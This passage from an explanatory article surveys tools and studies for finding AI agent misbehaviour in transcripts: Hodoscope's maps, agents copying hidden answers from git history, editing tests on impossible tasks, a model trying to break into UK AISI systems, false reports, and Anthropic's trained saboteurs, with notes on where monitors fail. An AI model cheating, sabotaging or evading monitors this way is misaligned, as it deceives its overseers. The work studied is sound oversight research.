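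Model A edits files and runs tests more often than it reads old code, but only reading old code distinguishes it from the other agents. Hodoscope colours areas of the plot with such distinctive activity red. Reviewers can click on any point to read the summary and the original command.

The tool can also rank a group's actions for reading, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading near-copies. It starts with the action that has the largest gap. It then scores each remaining action by multiplying its weight, which depends on the gap, by its distance from the nearest action already chosen, and picks the one with the highest score. A near-copy of the first action with a weight of 0.95 and a distance of 0.1 would score 0.095. An action with a weight of only 0.4 but a distance of 2 would score 0.8 and come next.

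### Answers left in the project's history

In Commit0, an agent gets a real software project with most of its code removed and has to write the missing parts. But the copy that agents received still had its full history in git, a tool that stores earlier versions of code. An agent could list those versions with the command "git log", find the original code and copy it.

Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models that OpenHands, a maker of software for coding agents, had tested on Commit0. A cluster of commands that read the project's history stood out in the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. These commands made up 163 of the model's 940 actions. The researchers opened a few and saw the agent find the original code and copy it.

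OpenHands then removed the history and ran the test again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the results:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
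| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have fallen from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others would have solved two fewer. Models often solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so a drop of two could easily be chance. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the repair, which is unexpected if it had lost a shortcut. Neither account reports how many other models OpenHands ran again, or whether any improved.

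The case against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, mainly because people read the transcripts and saw the copying, and because the model took nearly four times as long without the history. Its score is weaker evidence. If five tasks changed result and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, all five would worsen about once in 32 tries.

None of this was visible in the 50% score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect many similar cases, such as agents that found the answers to security puzzles on blogs or edited the code that graded them. They argue that nobody should trust an agent's test results without examining its logs.

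### An AI judge that saw nothing wrong

Agents had used the same trick before on SWE-bench, a test in which they fix known bugs in real software. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such "git log" command, run by the model iQuest-Coder-V1, and asked whether the command was suspicious. Opus called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, Opus flagged the command.

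This result comes from one command, and the hint may only have made Opus more willing to call a command suspicious. To check, the researchers would also have to show Opus innocent uses of "git log", since programmers routinely read a project's history.

They did run a larger test of hints on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. They added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's map to the judges' instructions and measured the chance that a judge would score a random cheating transcript above a random honest one. This chance rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating with the examples, down from 86% without them. The examples may have led it to look for those six kinds of cheating and neglect others, much as people's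 expectations lead them to miss patterns that nobody has named.

### How much reading the map saves

Zhong and colleagues estimate that Hodoscope reduces the work of reviewing by a factor of 6 to 23. For three sets of transcripts, they counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
|---|---|---|---|
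| Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Actions read in random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Actions read in Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Same, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |

The random figures are close to one divided by the share of bad actions, as expected. The improvement over random was largest where misbehaviour was rarest, which is encouraging. But comparing groups, the central idea of the method, made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench (last row). On the other two sets, the tool did almost as well by starting where the group's own actions were densest.

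For this table, a program with fixed rules decided which actions counted as bad, for example any edit to a test file, and no person read them. The figures therefore measure how soon a bad action would appear on a reviewer's screen, and the reviewer might still fail to recognise it, as Opus did. They also cover only the group known to contain the misbehaviour. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect could read the top action for each, and would reach the copying in Commit0 within 15 actions.

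The people who read the actions in the case studies were the tool's own developers. They report that each discovery took less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions. Two of them had helped to create ImpossibleBench, and the trick with git history on SWE-bench had been public for months, so they were well prepared to suspect a cluster of "git log" commands. This kind of cheating was already known, though not in Commit0, and someone who had thought to look for it there could have found it with a text search.

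A fairer test would use reviewers who had never heard of these exploits and would include maps of well-behaved agents, to measure false alarms.

Cost also limits the method. Summarising and embedding 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents each. At that rate, a company with 50 million transcripts a week and 40 actions in each would pay about $6 million a week. It could pay less by mapping only a sample or by using cheaper models, which worked about as well in the tests. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that avoids the expense by clustering the text of each step directly and using a language model only to name the clusters from a few examples. However, when Zhong and colleagues left out the summaries, the first bad action in the iQuest set dropped from third place to 31st.

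### A lineup of real and shuffled maps

Some part of the map will be red even if the groups behave identically. If 1,000 actions by one model form 100 clusters of ten, and the actions are split at random into two groups of 500, about two of the clusters will have at least nine of their ten actions from the same group. A reviewer who sees only those two clusters might well think of an explanation for the imbalance. This is the problem of multiple comparisons again, except that nobody has counted the comparisons. Zhong and colleagues say that the map is meant to guide attention and is not a statistical test.

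In 2009 the statistician Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a safeguard for patterns that people see in graphs. It works like a police lineup, in which a witness has to pick the suspect from a row of innocent people. For Hodoscope, it could go as follows:

1. A program shuffles the group labels, so that any real link between group and behaviour disappears, and draws the map again.
2. It repeats this until there are 19 shuffled maps, then places the real one among them at random.
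3. Someone who has never seen the real map picks the one with the most striking pattern.

If the groups don't differ, the real map is no more likely to stand out than the others, so the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice is therefore significant at the 5% level. If three viewers each saw a different set of shuffled maps, the chance that all three would pick the real one by luck is one in 8,000. The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what kind of pattern would count, so the method suits a search for unknown misbehaviour.

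The program has to shuffle the labels between whole transcripts. An agent that reads a project's history once will often read it ten more times in the same run, so a handful of runs can create a large cluster. Shuffling the labels of single actions would scatter these repeats over all the groups, and the real map would stand out from the shuffled ones even if only one run was unusual. When all the models have done the same tasks, the program should also shuffle labels only within each task, so that differences between tasks don't affect the result.

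A lineup can show that two groups differ, but not that either has misbehaved. Different models nearly always have different habits, so a comparison of MiniMax with GPT would probably find a difference whether or not either model had cheated. The test would be more useful for groups that should behave the same, such as one model before and after a minor update, or with and without a deadline in the prompt.

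### Misbehaviour that leaves no gap

If all three models in the invented example had a density of 0.17 for reading old code, the gap would be zero and nothing would turn red. Something similar may have happened with Commit0. The cluster stood out only for MiniMax-M2.5, although Neubig thinks the other models that lost points had also used the history to some degree.

A different comparison can expose a habit that the agents share. For ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's behaviour on normal tasks with its behaviour on impossible ones. Agents rarely edit tests or add special cases for them when honest work can succeed, so clusters of these behaviours appeared only in the impossible set. But someone has to choose what to compare, and a poor choice hides the behaviour.

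Actions that occur in only one or two runs may not form a cluster. Hodoscope would also have trouble detecting false claims, because it maps agents' tool calls and not their messages to users. Even if it mapped the messages, true and false reports of passed tests would land in the same place. A group of agents that skips tests might still show up indirectly, because it would have fewer actions than other groups in the part of the map for running tests.

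### Tools that start from a question

Most tools for analysing transcripts require the user to suspect something first. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns a question in ordinary language into precise criteria, then finds and counts the transcripts that meet them. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs, runs "scanners" over transcripts. A scanner can be a simple text search or a language model with instructions. Users can check a scanner against examples labelled by people, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

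*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a search develops. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of security tasks. The researchers read some of the failures and found that the agents sometimes refused to continue. A text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed those that were worded differently, so the researchers concluded that they needed a better scanner. They recommend reading more transcripts from rare but important categories than a proportional sample would include, and warn that exploration alone doesn't provide rigorous evidence.

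The two kinds of tool aren't sharply distinct. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving scanners an "other" category, with an explanation, so that they can record unexpected behaviour. This relies on the model to detect that something is odd, whereas Hodoscope leaves that to a person. For very long logs, *Transect* (2026) builds on Inspect Scout to produce an outline of a single run, with links to the original text.

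### What government evaluators found

In an early study, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each tried 71 security tasks ten times. Staff read a small selection and noticed that one model often refused. They then counted messages and found that about 30% of this model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model's score was therefore a poor measure of its ability. The refusals were common enough to notice in a few transcripts, so they weren't a weak signal. Counting messages showed how much of the result they had distorted.

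*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a system for finding rarer cases of cheating. Three AI models read each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat, and the system averages their confidence. People then checked every case of successful cheating. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench, CAISI found five in which OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the tests without properly fixing the fault, and two in which o3 had looked up a newer version of the code. On another benchmark, GPT-5 found the answers to security puzzles online three times.

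Someone who read a random 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had about a 59% chance of missing all five cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating. It recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then tightening their instructions after people have checked the flags. The AI reviewers became considerably more reliable when they also received the intended solution, which is useful for tests but rarely available for ordinary users' requests.

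More recently, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked tried to cheat on the institute's security tasks at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At that rate, 50 runs would contain about seven attempts, so a reader's main difficulty would be recognising them. UK AISI used an AI monitor to detect cheating and calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. They are lower bounds only if the monitor also raised few false alarms, which UK AISI had worked to reduce.

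Asking the models didn't help much. When UK AISI questioned them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A security alert revealed the most serious attempt. A configuration error had made one model's task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's systems.

### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

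OpenAI uses people's reactions to decide where to look for misbehaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged. The judges then consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and sort their findings into themes. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

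Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Sheahan gives no counts, so it is hard to say how useful this signal is. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those break a rule, compared with 1% of the rest. A reviewer who reads only the conversations where the mood worsens will find violations twice as fast as one who reads only the others, but will find only about 18% of all violations. Phi will be about 0.03.

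Part of the doubling could also come from the judges. If they were more likely to blame ChatGPT when they could see that the user was unhappy, they would find more violations in those conversations even if the true rates were equal. Hiding the user's later messages from the judges would test this, but it would also hide some real evidence, as in the case of the macro.

The method is likely to miss misbehaviour that users enjoy, such as the flattery of the GPT-4o update. Potts and Sudhof found that users don't openly complain about some failures, and the method is likely to miss many of these too.

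Sheahan reports that the judges also found known differences between models without being told what to expect, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. This is a reasonable check, but users had already complained publicly about GPT-5's tone, and finding a fault that nobody has reported yet would be a harder test.

### Saboteurs hidden by an average

Anthropic has tested what a person adds after an AI system has searched the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. They also included two models without this training. An automated auditor put the models through about 700 test scenarios, scored the transcripts and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real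 audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

The automated reports and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. The researcher identified all five models correctly, a result that guessing would produce about once in 32 tries, and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. Most of the evidence came from reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

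The automated auditor noticed the sabotage. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the evidence disappeared when it combined them. In an invented example, a harmless model's 2,100 transcripts average 2 out of 10. A saboteur's transcripts look the same, except that ten contain plain sabotage and score 10. The saboteur's average is then 2.04, a difference that could easily be chance. But anyone who sorts the transcripts by score will find the ten at the top.

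Part of the researcher's work could therefore be automated by always listing the highest-scoring transcripts. Someone would still have had to judge them, because all five models sometimes behaved strangely. One of the two harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the researcher remained somewhat suspicious of both. The comparison group also mattered here, because the saboteurs and the harmless models would all have stood out clearly against Anthropic's public model at the time.

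The test was small, with one expert and five models, and the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. In a real audit, the low-prevalence effect could make a person more reluctant to raise an alarm.

Sorting also works only for sabotage that is obvious in at least a few transcripts. If the saboteur had done every task slightly worse, so that each score rose by 0.3, the top of the list would have looked ordinary, but the average would have revealed the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect this kind of sabotage to be much harder to catch. They say auditors might have to compare average performance across many tasks, which they haven't seen their automated auditors do well.
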